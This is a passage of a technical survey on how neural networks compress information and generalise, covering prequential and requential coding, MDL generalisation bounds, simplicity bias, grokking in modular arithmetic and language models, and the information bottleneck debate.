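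They compared estimates of this coefficient with the compressibility of Pythia, a family of public language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They compressed each model, for instance by rounding its weights, until its loss rose by a set amount. Models with a higher estimated coefficient could be compressed less, and for rounding the relation was close to linear over much of training. The agreement is encouraging, but it only checks one estimate against another, because nobody knows the true coefficient of a large language model.

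### Sending labels instead of weights

Rounding starts from the finished weights, but the prequential code doesn't need to send any weights, because the sender and receiver train identical networks as the data arrive, using the same random choices. Here both already have the photographs, so the sender transmits only the labels. With ten classes, the first block takes about 3.3 bits per label, because the untrained network predicts no better than chance. Later blocks take fewer bits per label as the network improves.

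The receiver ends up with all the labels and the trained network, although the sender transmits no weights. The length of the message is the sum of the network's losses on each block, measured just before it trains on that block, which is the area under the loss curve.

Some of that length reflects unpredictability in the labels that the finished network can't remove. Subtracting that part gives an estimate of how much information the network absorbed. In this invented example, the sender has 1,000 labels, and the finished network needs 0.6 bits to encode each new label.

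| Labels | Bits per label when sent | Bits per label for the finished network | Excess bits in the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 200 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 540 |
| 201 to 400 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 280 |
| 401 to 600 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 601 to 800 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 40 |
| 801 to 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 20 |

The message takes 1,600 bits, of which 600 would still be needed with the finished network. The other 1,000 are the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. This area is large only when the network keeps learning for a long time. It would be zero with random labels, because the curve would stay at 3.3, and small with a trivial rule, because the curve would drop almost immediately.

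*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result depends on the training method as well as the data. A higher learning rate, for instance, might give worse predictions early on but a better network at the end. The result also depends on the starting network, since one that already has most of an ability may need only a few examples to bring it out and so absorbs few bits.

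*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives two reasons why the subtraction isn't rigorous. First, the 1,600 bits are only an upper limit on the shortest description of the labels and network together, and the 600 are only an upper limit on the shortest description of the labels given the network. The difference between them needn't be an upper or lower limit on the shortest description of the network. Second, even if a 1,000-bit description of the network exists, it might take far too long to run. The paper still recommends the method for crude estimates of *epiplexity*, its measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract.

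The full message avoids both problems because it is a real code for the labels and the network together. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used it to show that deep networks compress their training labels, even when the total includes the bits needed to describe the network. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. The table gives lengths in thousands of bits.

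| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list of labels | 199 | 166 |
| Sending weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Sending weights after specialised compression | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The networks used for the last row classified 99.5% of new digits and 93% of new photographs correctly. Blier and Ollivier also tried a method that trains a network to minimise its description length directly. On CIFAR-10, it produced a code about twice as long as the prequential one and a much less accurate network. They found this surprising and could not fully explain it.

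No code can do the same for random labels, because there are far fewer short messages than possible sets of labels. The chance that any given code saves more than about 20 bits on 50,000 random labels is roughly one in a million. Describing a network that has memorised them must therefore take about 166,000 bits, whatever code is used. With the true labels, the network and the labels together fit into 45,300 bits.

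### Letting the network write its own training data

The prequential code works less well for language models. Text contains a lot that no model can predict, and the sender has to use bits to encode all of it, even after the model has stopped learning. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by not requiring the sender to transmit any particular text.

Their method uses two networks, a student and a stronger teacher. The teacher usually learns from real data while the student trains. At each step, the student generates numbered candidate batches of text from its own probabilities, using a random seed that the receiver also has. The sender uses the teacher to choose one batch, by a rule that makes the chosen batches follow the teacher's probabilities. The message records only that batch's number. The receiver uses an identical student to regenerate the batch,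 then trains that student on it, without needing the teacher.

If the two networks agree, the first candidate is good enough and the step takes almost no bits. Otherwise, the step needs roughly as many bits as are added by encoding the teacher's text with the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. If the teacher is Shannon's four-letter source and the student assigns equal probability to all four letters, this adds 0.25 bits per letter, so a batch of 1,000 letters takes about 250 bits plus some 20 bits of overhead. The prequential code would use 2,000 bits to encode a specific batch.

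But finding the right batch would mean searching through about 2²⁵⁰ candidates. Smaller batches make the search easier but the code longer. Qiu and colleagues calculate the code's length without sending anything. They draw text directly from the teacher and add up the penalties, which takes about 2.3 times as much compute as ordinary training.

The tests used networks with 100 million weights, trained on 2 billion tokens of text or images. The requential code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential code. The prequential code was longer than the 400 megabytes needed to store the weights at 32 bits each. The requential code was shorter than the 50 megabytes needed to store them after rounding each to 4 bits.

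The code came to around one bit per weight for language models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio for getting the most out of a compute budget. At that rate, Chinchilla would take up about 9 gigabytes instead of 140. That is a guess, because Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and the largest network in the experiments had one billion. The code describes the student, which only approximates the teacher.

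Larger networks were more compressible. They needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach a given loss, even as the number of weights grew about a hundredfold. Averaging the predictions of several networks also reduced the number of bits needed. When each network trained on 20 tokens per weight, larger ones needed more bits in total but fewer per weight. Rounding the weights could never show this, because it uses bits for every weight, whether or not the weight holds any information.

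Part of the large networks' advantage may come from the extra computation they do during decoding. Qiu and colleagues think smaller networks might also compress further with a large network's help. So the result doesn't prove that a small network contains more information than a large one with the same loss.

### From a short code to a guarantee

A short code can guarantee that a network generalises. The simplest version applies to error rates on n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

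error on new data ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where L is the network's code length in bits. The reason is that there are few short codes. One wrong network might fit the training data by luck, and if there are enough candidates, one of them probably will. But if only a few networks have short codes, it is unlikely that any of them fits thousands of examples by luck. The code has to be fixed before anyone sees the data, or it could simply give the shortest codeword to whichever network fits best.

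With 50,000 training examples and 99% confidence, a network described in 5,000 bits has an error rate on new data at most 19 percentage points above its training error. The limit rises to 59 points for a 50,000-bit description. The CIFAR-10 network's raw weights take 53 million bits, which puts the limit over 1,900 points, too high to guarantee anything.

Qiu and colleagues put their code lengths into a similar formula for language models. For networks trained on 2 billion single-character tokens, the guaranteed loss on new text fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as network size grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. With 20 tokens per weight, their guarantees were also better than those for a hypothetical method that rounds every weight to 4 bits without losing accuracy. If code length per training token keeps falling with scale, as it did in these experiments, the guaranteed gap between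 training and test loss will shrink towards zero.

The formula also tracks memorisation. When a network trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but the code grew faster than the loss fell. The best guarantee came after about one pass through the data.

### A measure that needs no test set

Yang and colleagues also start from the length of the prequential message, but they subtract the finished network's total loss on its own training labels and call the result *regret*. If the finished network in the invented example needed 0.1 bits per training label, the regret would be 1,600 − 100 = 1,500 bits. Calculating regret doesn't require a test set.

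They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, varying their depth and training settings, and compared the regret with the *generalisation gap*, the difference between performance on new data and on training data. The correlation was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in errors. An established estimate of the information in the weights had correlations of only 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for errors. The best alternative, which adds a measure from the information bottleneck (a theory about what activations retain), reached 0.84 and 0.72. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, correlations across 99 networks were also around 0.9 or higher. Three of those networks had barely learned their training data and had negative regret, which can't be a description length.

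These correlations are impressive but less surprising than they look. The regret splits exactly into two parts:

regret = excess description length + (number of examples × generalisation gap in loss).

In the invented example, 1,500 = 1,000 + 1,000 × 0.5. The gap in loss is therefore one of the two parts of the regret, so the gap and the regret should be strongly correlated unless the excess description length cancels the gap out. The regret is still useful, because its information about new data comes from labels the network hasn't yet trained on. But a high correlation with the gap isn't independent evidence that compression causes generalisation.

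Yang and colleagues also prove that the regret is, on average, at least as large as a certain description length of the weights. To define this length, they imagine repeatedly drawing new labels for the same photographs from the same source and retraining the network each time. Final weights that come up more often get shorter codewords.

The proof assumes that the trained network gives its training labels at least as much probability as someone would who had to infer them from only the photographs and the final weights. Yang and colleagues expect this to hold when the network fits its training data well and many different sets of labels lead to the same weights. The assumption fails for networks that underfit or memorise heavily, and nobody can check it directly for a real network.

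Even where the condition holds, the theorem uses "description length" in an unusual sense. If the photographs almost completely determine the labels, as they do in CIFAR-10, nearly every repetition has the same labels and ends with the same weights. Those weights then take close to zero bits to describe, however complicated they are. The theorem leads to a generalisation guarantee, but only for a fixed collection of examples split at random into training and test sets, not for all future data.

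### Which regularity a network picks

Most of this evidence concerns how many bits a network has absorbed. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) examines whether MDL can also predict what a network will learn. *Simplicity bias* is the well-documented tendency of neural networks to favour simple rules over complex ones.

The MDL formula adds the fixed number of bits needed to describe a rule to the bits needed for each label the rule doesn't predict perfectly. Suppose that one rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.6 bits per label, while another takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.3. With 1,000 labels, the simple rule gives the shorter total, 700 bits against 1,300. With 10,000 labels, the complex rule does, with 4,000 bits against 6,100. The totals are equal at 3,000 labels, so a learner that minimised description length would switch to the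 complex rule beyond that point.

To test this, the researchers trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Each digit also had a colour that correlated with the right answer in the training data. Some images carried a watermark, a small pattern along one edge that helped predict the answer, but a network had to learn many of these patterns to use them. The researchers estimated the description length of each rule from the area above the final loss, using data in which only that rule's clue was informative. Then they trained ordinary networks on different amounts of data and checked which clue they relied on.

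With little data, the networks used colour, and with more, they changed to shape. The predicted and observed points of change had a correlation of 0.976 across all the experiments, including those with watermarks. Networks stopped using colour sooner when it was less reliable, and took longer to start relying on watermarks when there were more watermark patterns to learn. The changes were gradual, though, while the theory predicts a sudden switch. That may be because a network can rely partly on both clues, whereas each rule in the theory used only one.

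The test was fairly artificial. The researchers measured description length by how fast a network learned each rule, so "simple" here means quick to learn, and they may only have predicted how networks learn several clues together from how they learn each one alone. This is still better evidence than a correlation among finished networks, because the researchers changed the clues themselves and the networks' behaviour changed as predicted.

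It also shows that a shorter description doesn't always generalise better. A network that relies on colour fails when the colours change. With enough data, networks switched from using digit shape to using watermarks, which predicted the training labels better. The watermarks were useless once they were no longer linked to the labels, so in that case training on less data gave a more reliable network.

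### Does compression explain generalisation?

Compressibility might accompany generalisation without explaining it, and this is basically the case for the prequential code. This code encodes each label before the network has trained on it, so the message is short exactly when the network predicts new labels well. Blier and Ollivier say that the code's efficiency comes directly from the network's ability to generalise, so it would be circular to explain that ability by the short code.

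The guarantees are harder to dismiss. If a network fits its training data and has a short code, it must do nearly as well on new data of the same kind, however the network and the code were found. This explains why such a network generalises, but not why training produces networks with short codes when the same weights could have memorised the training data. Marty and colleagues' results suggest that networks learn regularities with short descriptions first, and those with longer descriptions when there is enough data to justify them, but this describes the tendency more than it explains it.

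The guarantees also don't imply that a network without a known short code will generalise poorly, since it may have a short code that nobody has found. Before requential coding, the best available codes made large networks look more complex than small ones, even though the large ones generalised better.

There is good evidence that learning moves a network's weights towards a short description without a designer choosing it, provided that the data contain regularities. But this description is a recipe for repeating the training. A receiver has to redo the whole training run and ends up with a network of the original size, which takes just as much computation to use. The requential code also never gets shorter as training goes on, because it still includes the information used to teach the student things it has since forgotten. If a network memorised its answers and only later replaced them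 with a rule, as happens in *grokking*, the code would include the information for both.

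## Grokking: a network that replaces memorised answers with a rule

Most networks improve on their training data and on new data at roughly the same time, so it is hard to tell when they stop memorising answers and start learning a rule. In *grokking*, the two improvements happen at different times. The network gets every training example right early on but still fails on new ones. After far more training on the same data, it suddenly gets the new ones right too.

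*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this in small networks that filled in arithmetic tables. One network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around. It got almost all of that half right within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalising before 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to master the other half. The network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with no indication that 5 comes after 4.

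On some tables, the networks never generalised in the time allowed. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the entries they were trained on, as a network memorises random labels, even when those entries made up 95% of the table.

### Adding numbers as angles

Modular addition works like a clock. On a clock with five hours, numbered 0 to 4, 3 + 4 = 2, because counting past 4 returns to 0. A table of all the answers has 25 entries. A rule can replace the table by giving each number an angle, at 72° per hour, and adding the angles. Then 3 is 216°, 4 is 288°, and their sum is 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the angle for 2.

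A network can do this with ordinary multiplication and addition if it stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 3 and 4, they give −0.81 and 0.59, which are the coordinates of 144°. The network can then score each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between the answer's angle and the sum's angle. The score is 1 when the two angles match and lower otherwise. The table shows the scores for 3 + 4, first with 72° per hour, then with 144° per hour.

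| Possible answer | Score at 72° per hour | Score at 144° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

One set of angles is enough to find the answer here, but a second makes it stand out more. On a bigger clock with 113 hours, one set gives the best wrong answer a score of 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's. Different sets give high scores to different wrong answers, so the right answer's lead grows when the network adds the scores from several sets.

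Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a network had learned this method by itself. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right, but took about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, to generalise to the rest.

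The finished network used five sets of angles, or *frequencies*. Its first layer turned each number into sines and cosines, its middle layers combined them using the trigonometric identities, and its last layer scored the answers. Deleting all frequencies except these five from the output scores cut the loss by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the part of the internal signal that carried the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely. These results are strong evidence that the network depended on the rule and on little else.

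Listing the 3,830 training answers takes about 26,000 bits, and listing the whole table takes 87,000. Choosing five frequencies from the 56 available takes 22 bits, and the instructions for combining them are just as short for any other modulus. The rule is therefore far shorter than the list, and it also gives the answers left out of training. But learning the rule doesn't shrink the network, which still has roughly 227,000 weights and does the same amount of arithmetic for each answer.

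It also isn't the shortest rule available. Other networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on the same problem used two to nine frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a simpler type of network uses about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 here.

### What happens during the delay

Nanda and colleagues tracked the rule through training with two measurements. *Restricted loss* measures how well the rule works alone, by keeping only the five frequencies in the output scores. *Excluded loss* measures how well the network performs on the training data without the rule, by deleting only those frequencies.

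| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

A *circuit* is an internal mechanism that does a particular job. The circuit for the rule grew gradually over thousands of epochs while test loss barely moved. Test loss dropped only when the network shed its memorised answers, which had presumably been interfering with its answers to new pairs. These phases concern the weights, unlike the two phases proposed in information bottleneck theory, which concern activations.

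The network's weights also shrank during circuit formation, and more sharply during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights they added to the training goal. Their networks never generalised without weight decay or another technique that discourages memorisation.

Nobody can calculate the two measurements without knowing which frequencies the finished network will use, so researchers can use them to explain the jump afterwards but not to forecast it.

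It is also unclear how the circuit starts to form, since each part is useless without the others. Nanda and colleagues favour a "lottery ticket" explanation, in which the random starting weights contain weak versions of many circuits and training strengthens the ones that happen to help. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also explains the frequencies this way, using experiments and theory for two-layer networks.

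### Why the rule wins

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) asked why training would discard memorised answers that already work. A network that gets every training example right can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident. That takes larger output scores, and usually larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training therefore favours the circuit that produces the same scores with smaller weights. Varma and colleagues call that circuit more *efficient*, though it may need just as much computation.

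The rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are, while memorising needs larger weights with each added example, so the rule needs smaller weights once there are enough examples. This is much like the break-even point in minimum description length, but measured by the size of the weights instead of in bits. The two measures can differ, because a small weight can have as many digits as a large one.

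The rule eventually replaces the memorised answers because it is more efficient, but this takes time because the rule is slower to learn. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation with two competing lookup tables, one of which also had the right answers for new examples. Test loss fell immediately when they made both tables equally quick to learn, and the generalising table never replaced the other when they made it less efficient.

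Their theory implies a *critical dataset size*, below which a network should prefer memorising. They tested several predictions on addition modulo 113:

- *Memorising should cost more as data grows.* Networks that memorised random labels needed larger weights for the same scores when they had more examples. Networks that used the rule did not. The cost varied a lot between random starting points, though, and the cheapest memorising networks were more efficient than those using the rule.
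- *A network should give up the rule if its dataset becomes too small.* They trained networks on the whole table and then continued on only part of it. Below a certain size, accuracy on the rest fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. They called this *ungrokking*.
- *The strength of weight decay shouldn't affect where this happens.* The curves for different strengths almost coincided.
- *Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture.* They trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and at least six settled at middling test accuracy, such as 83%.

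The theory allowed for mixtures without requiring them, and six out of 200 is not many. Ungrokking is much better evidence, because it appeared on other tasks too and hardly anyone would have expected a network to lose a perfect rule when trained only on examples it already got right. It also means that a network that has found a rule keeps it only while it has enough data to make memorising less efficient than the rule.

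### Measuring complexity as it rises and falls

The experiments on efficiency measured the size of the weights, not the length of their description. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, tried to measure that length. At each stage of training, they rounded the network's weights and simplified its weight matrices as far as they could without changing the training loss by more than a set amount. They then compressed the result with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor. Unlike the prequential code, which can only grow during training, this file can shrink when the network drops what it memorised.

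The file grew while the networks memorised answers to four kinds of arithmetic modulo 113, then shrank as they generalised. When networks were trained with no penalty on complexity, the file stayed large and the networks never generalised.

This is what the compression account predicts, but the result depends heavily on the method. When DeMoss and colleagues compressed the raw weights with bzip2, the file size hardly changed, because most of the digits in a network's weights are noise. When they only rounded the weights first, they missed the rise and fall in compressed size in some of the networks trained with ordinary weight decay. Their clearest results come from networks trained with an extra penalty on the complexity of the weight matrices and with noise that wipes out fine detail in the weights. This training pushes networks towards small files, so the drop in size is less informative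 than the fact that it coincided with generalisation.

Even the smallest files were too large to guarantee anything about performance on new data. DeMoss and colleagues showed that complexity can fall during training, but their shortest description was still far longer than the one Nanda and colleagues worked out by hand.

### Grokking without weight decay

The first published example of grokking is a problem for the efficiency account because it used no weight decay. Power and colleagues had turned it off for the division run to show how late generalisation can begin. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their account. They suspect that gradient descent itself also pushes networks towards efficient circuits, but more weakly than weight decay does, which would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay but still possible.

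Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) proposed a different cause in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. A *feature* is something a network computes from its input and uses to find an answer. In the "lazy" regime, a network fits its training data by recombining the features its random starting weights provide. In the "rich" regime, it learns new features. They argue that grokking happens when the starting features are good enough to fit the training examples but not to generalise, and the network is slow to change them.

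Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny changes to the weights can fit the data, so the features stay nearly fixed for longer and the delay grows. The delay disappears when the constant is small. This worked on the type of transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Kumar and colleagues also produced grokking without weight decay while the weights grew, so shrinking weights can't explain that result.

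*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) had already induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and linked it to the size of the weights. Kumar and colleagues explain this link by arguing that large starting weights delay generalisation because they make the network lazy.

Nanda's networks failed to grok without weight decay, even though it isn't necessary for grokking. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) traced such failures to rounding error. A network that already gets every training example right can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores. Once the right answer's score is ahead by about 17 points, the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds away the other answers' contributions. The calculated loss becomes exactly zero, and learning stalls. When the researchers replaced the formula that causes the rounding, networks grokked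 without weight decay, even though their weights grew substantially.

They also removed the delay by changing how the numbers were encoded. Normally each number modulo 113 has its own input unit. When they gave each number a random 14-digit binary code instead, memorising became harder, and accuracy on training and test pairs rose together. Grokking therefore depends partly on how the input is encoded.

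Other recent work points the same way, with some disagreement about how much weight decay matters:

- *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic with no weight decay and growing weights, and rejects the idea that the jump requires weight decay to clean up memorised answers.
- *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) reports perfect test accuracy without weight decay after training on 80% of the table. That is weaker evidence about the delay, since Nanda's networks generalised immediately with 60% or more.
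- *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that weight decay was the most important factor, but only within a narrow range. Five setups of the same width all grokked when their weights had shrunk to about the same average size.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the two accounts. A network quickly reaches a lazy solution that fits the data, then drifts slowly through solutions that fit equally well, towards one with smaller weights and better features. This seems about right for networks with weight decay. The memorising circuit and the lazy solution are probably often two names for the same thing. Weight decay is one of several forces that can move a network away from it.

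Mathematicians have proved that grokking occurs in very simple models. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves this for a form of linear regression with weight decay, and shows that adjusting the training settings can lengthen or remove the delay before the model generalises. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) proves that grokking can also occur without weight decay. Its model has one weak feature that determines the answer and hundreds of irrelevant ones that match the training answers by chance. The model fits the irrelevant features quickly and learns the weak feature slowly, in a time roughly inversely proportional to that feature's strength. Too much weight decay prevents the model from learning the weak feature.

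These proofs weaken grokking as evidence for compression. Gning and Dohmatob's model has no table to replace and no algorithm to discover, yet its accuracy curves show the same late jump. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) had already reported such jumps in methods that aren't neural networks. A late jump shows only that the network learned something useful slowly. To show that it replaced a table with a rule, researchers have to examine its internal computations, as Nanda and colleagues did.

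### Does it happen in language models?

The toy networks train on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, while a language model typically trains on most of its text about once. This difference affects whether a network groks. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on five-digit addition with fresh examples at every step, training and test loss fell together. The network grokked when they instead trained it repeatedly on the same 700 examples.

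Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights trained in roughly one pass over its text. They found that the model learned different groups of text at different times rather than in a single jump, and that its scores on related test questions rose later.

OLMoE is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each input through only some of its subnetworks. The routes that a group of texts took through the model kept becoming more alike after the loss on those texts had levelled off. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model finding structure that the texts share. The similarity of the routes correlated with test scores at above 0.9 in absolute value for mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry, but Li and colleagues had at most ten snapshots of the model to compare.

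The evidence for the jumps is weaker. Li and colleagues grouped test questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, so each group's score was bound to rise at that point. They also gave each snapshot some extra training before testing it, which makes it harder to attribute the results to pretraining alone.

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) criticise the extra training and the lack of a separate test set. They trained their own models, with 35 to 130 million weights, and tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences such as "Paula references Robert" to ungrammatical ones such as "Paula reference Robert". They then separated sentences whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from those whose key phrase had not.

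On five grammatical patterns, their main model reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases 100 to 900 steps before it did on the unfamiliar ones, in runs of 2,000 steps. Random splits of the same sizes didn't reproduce the lag. But the familiar phrases probably also contain more common words, which a model may learn sooner simply because they are common. The researchers also started with 67 patterns and excluded those unsuitable for the test, including many that the model learned too early or never learned well. A sixth suitable pattern showed no lag.

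The number of bits needed to encode the unfamiliar phrases fell mostly during the lag. This means the data was compressed, but the model's own description didn't necessarily get shorter. In fact, the internal signals that separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences spread over more independent directions afterwards, which doesn't look much like a network settling on a few frequencies.

The toy case of modular addition shows that a network can replace memorised answers with a much shorter rule, but there is little evidence yet that language models do so as suddenly. Varma and colleagues give a good reason to expect a more gradual change. Modular addition has a memorising solution that is learned quickly and a general one that is learned slowly, with nothing in between, whereas a language model needs many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, which it learns at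 different speeds. Muckatira and colleagues saw something like this in their models, whose overall training loss fell smoothly while individual grammatical patterns improved at different times.

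## What a network's internal signals keep and discard

Grokking changes a network's weights, but a network can also compress its activations, even if its weights never become simpler. Two photographs of a cat on different sofas produce different values in a network's first layer but may produce almost the same values in the last, because the network only has to name the animal.

Because this compression is lossy, researchers need to measure which bits a layer keeps as well as how many.

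### Mutual information and the bottleneck

*Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X given Y).

Suppose X is one of eight equally likely photographs, each showing a cat or a dog on a sofa in one of four colours. Identifying the photograph takes 3 bits. If it is known to show a cat, four photographs remain, and identifying it takes only 2 bits. The animal therefore carries 1 bit of information about the photograph. The measure is symmetric, so the photograph also carries 1 bit about the animal.

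The *information bottleneck* applies this to a network. X is the input, Y is the label the network should predict, and Z is its internal representation of the input. The best representation minimises

I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z).

I(X;Z) is the number of bits that Z keeps about the photograph, and I(Y;Z) is the number of bits it keeps about the animal. β sets the weight given to each bit about the animal. The table gives the result for four representations, and lower values are better.

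| What Z keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | Result if β = 2 | Result if β = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and colour | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Animal only | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Colour only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When β is 2, the best choice is to keep the information about the animal and discard the colour. When β is ½, the penalty for keeping even the bit about the animal outweighs its benefit, so it is best to keep nothing.

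Varying β traces a curve of the most information a representation can hold about the label for each amount it holds about the input. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) describes the bottleneck as lossy compression with error measured by logarithmic loss, which language-model developers also track during training.

### Fit first, compress later

In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed judging every layer of a network by these two quantities. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so it can't recover information that an earlier layer lost.

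They also argued that "compression is thus necessary for generalization". A representation with 3 bits about the input sorts inputs into about eight (2³) groups, and a few hundred labelled examples are enough to learn each group's label. But a raw photograph contains so many bits that nearly every photograph forms its own group, so the labels of old photographs don't help label a new one.

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) looked for this compression in small networks that had to sort 4,096 12-bit patterns into two classes. The class depended only on which of 64 groups a pattern belonged to, so at least half of the 12 bits were irrelevant. To measure information, the researchers divided each neuron's output range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and counted which combinations of bins occurred with which patterns and labels.

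In 50 networks trained from different starting weights, the layers gained information about the label for the first few hundred epochs, then lost information about the input over the thousands of epochs that followed.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the loss of information to randomness in training. *Stochastic gradient descent* adjusts the weights using a small random batch of examples at a time. Once the error is small, the adjustments depend mostly on which examples are in the batch, so the weights move randomly. They argued that this random movement erases information that doesn't affect the error, and that this is largely why deep networks don't overfit (fit the training examples at the expense of new ones).

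Compression would have been a very broad explanation of why networks generalise when they have enough weights to memorise. But even in these experiments, it didn't always help. When the networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, the second phase removed information about the label too.

### The shape of a neuron's output

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases and then changed only the *activation function*. The original networks used tanh, which squeezes a neuron's total input into the range from −1 to 1. They replaced it with the more common ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Information about the input then rose throughout training, with no compression phase in the ReLU layers. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on handwritten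 digits, using another way of estimating information.

A single neuron that receives the inputs 0.5 and 1 shows why. With a weight of 1, tanh gives 0.46 and 0.76, which fall in different bins. With a weight of 10, it gives 0.99991 and 0.999999996, which fall in the same bin. The weights usually grow during training, so most outputs end up close to −1 or 1. A neuron that uses all thirty bins can hold up to 4.9 bits, but one that uses only the two end bins holds about 1. With ReLU, the same change in weight moves the outputs from 0.5 and 1 to 5 and 10, which are easier to tell apart.

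Saxe and colleagues also tested the other parts of the theory:

- *Is randomness the cause?* They trained networks on all the examples at once, which removes the randomness from each adjustment. The tanh networks compressed just as much.
- *Does a network have to compress to generalise?* ReLU networks generalised without compressing. So did networks with no activation function, for which the researchers could calculate the information exactly after assuming a fixed amount of noise.
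- *Does compression ensure generalisation?* Tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns compressed substantially and still overfitted.

These results rule out the two-phase account as a general explanation of why networks generalise, but networks can still discard information. In another experiment, only 30 of 100 inputs affected the answer. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while total information about the input kept rising. The network was discarding irrelevant information while it was still learning the task, which measuring only the total would have missed.

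### What the bins were measuring

The outputs 0.99991 and 0.999999996 share a bin, but a later layer could in principle tell them apart. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) showed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that if a network has no internal noise and uses a function such as tanh, distinct inputs almost always produce distinct activations. The true mutual information between the 4,096 patterns and any layer is therefore 12 bits, before and after training, even in a layer with two neurons. With continuous inputs it is infinite. The drop that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured can't have been a drop in mutual information.

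To find out what had dropped, Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to every neuron, which makes the information finite because the noise blurs nearby activations together. On handwritten digits, a network with a small amount of noise made about 50 errors, the same as one without. The noisy version of the original tanh network compressed when activations for inputs of the same class moved into tight clusters. The binned measure followed the same clustering in networks without noise.

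Clustering changes how a network organises its inputs, which is arguably more interesting than how many bits it keeps. But a network can cluster inputs without losing the differences within a cluster. In a network that classified handwritten digits, Goldfeld and colleagues recorded only whether each neuron's output was positive or negative. Nearly all of the 10,000 test images still had their own pattern in every layer, although images of the same digit had moved closer together in the later layers.

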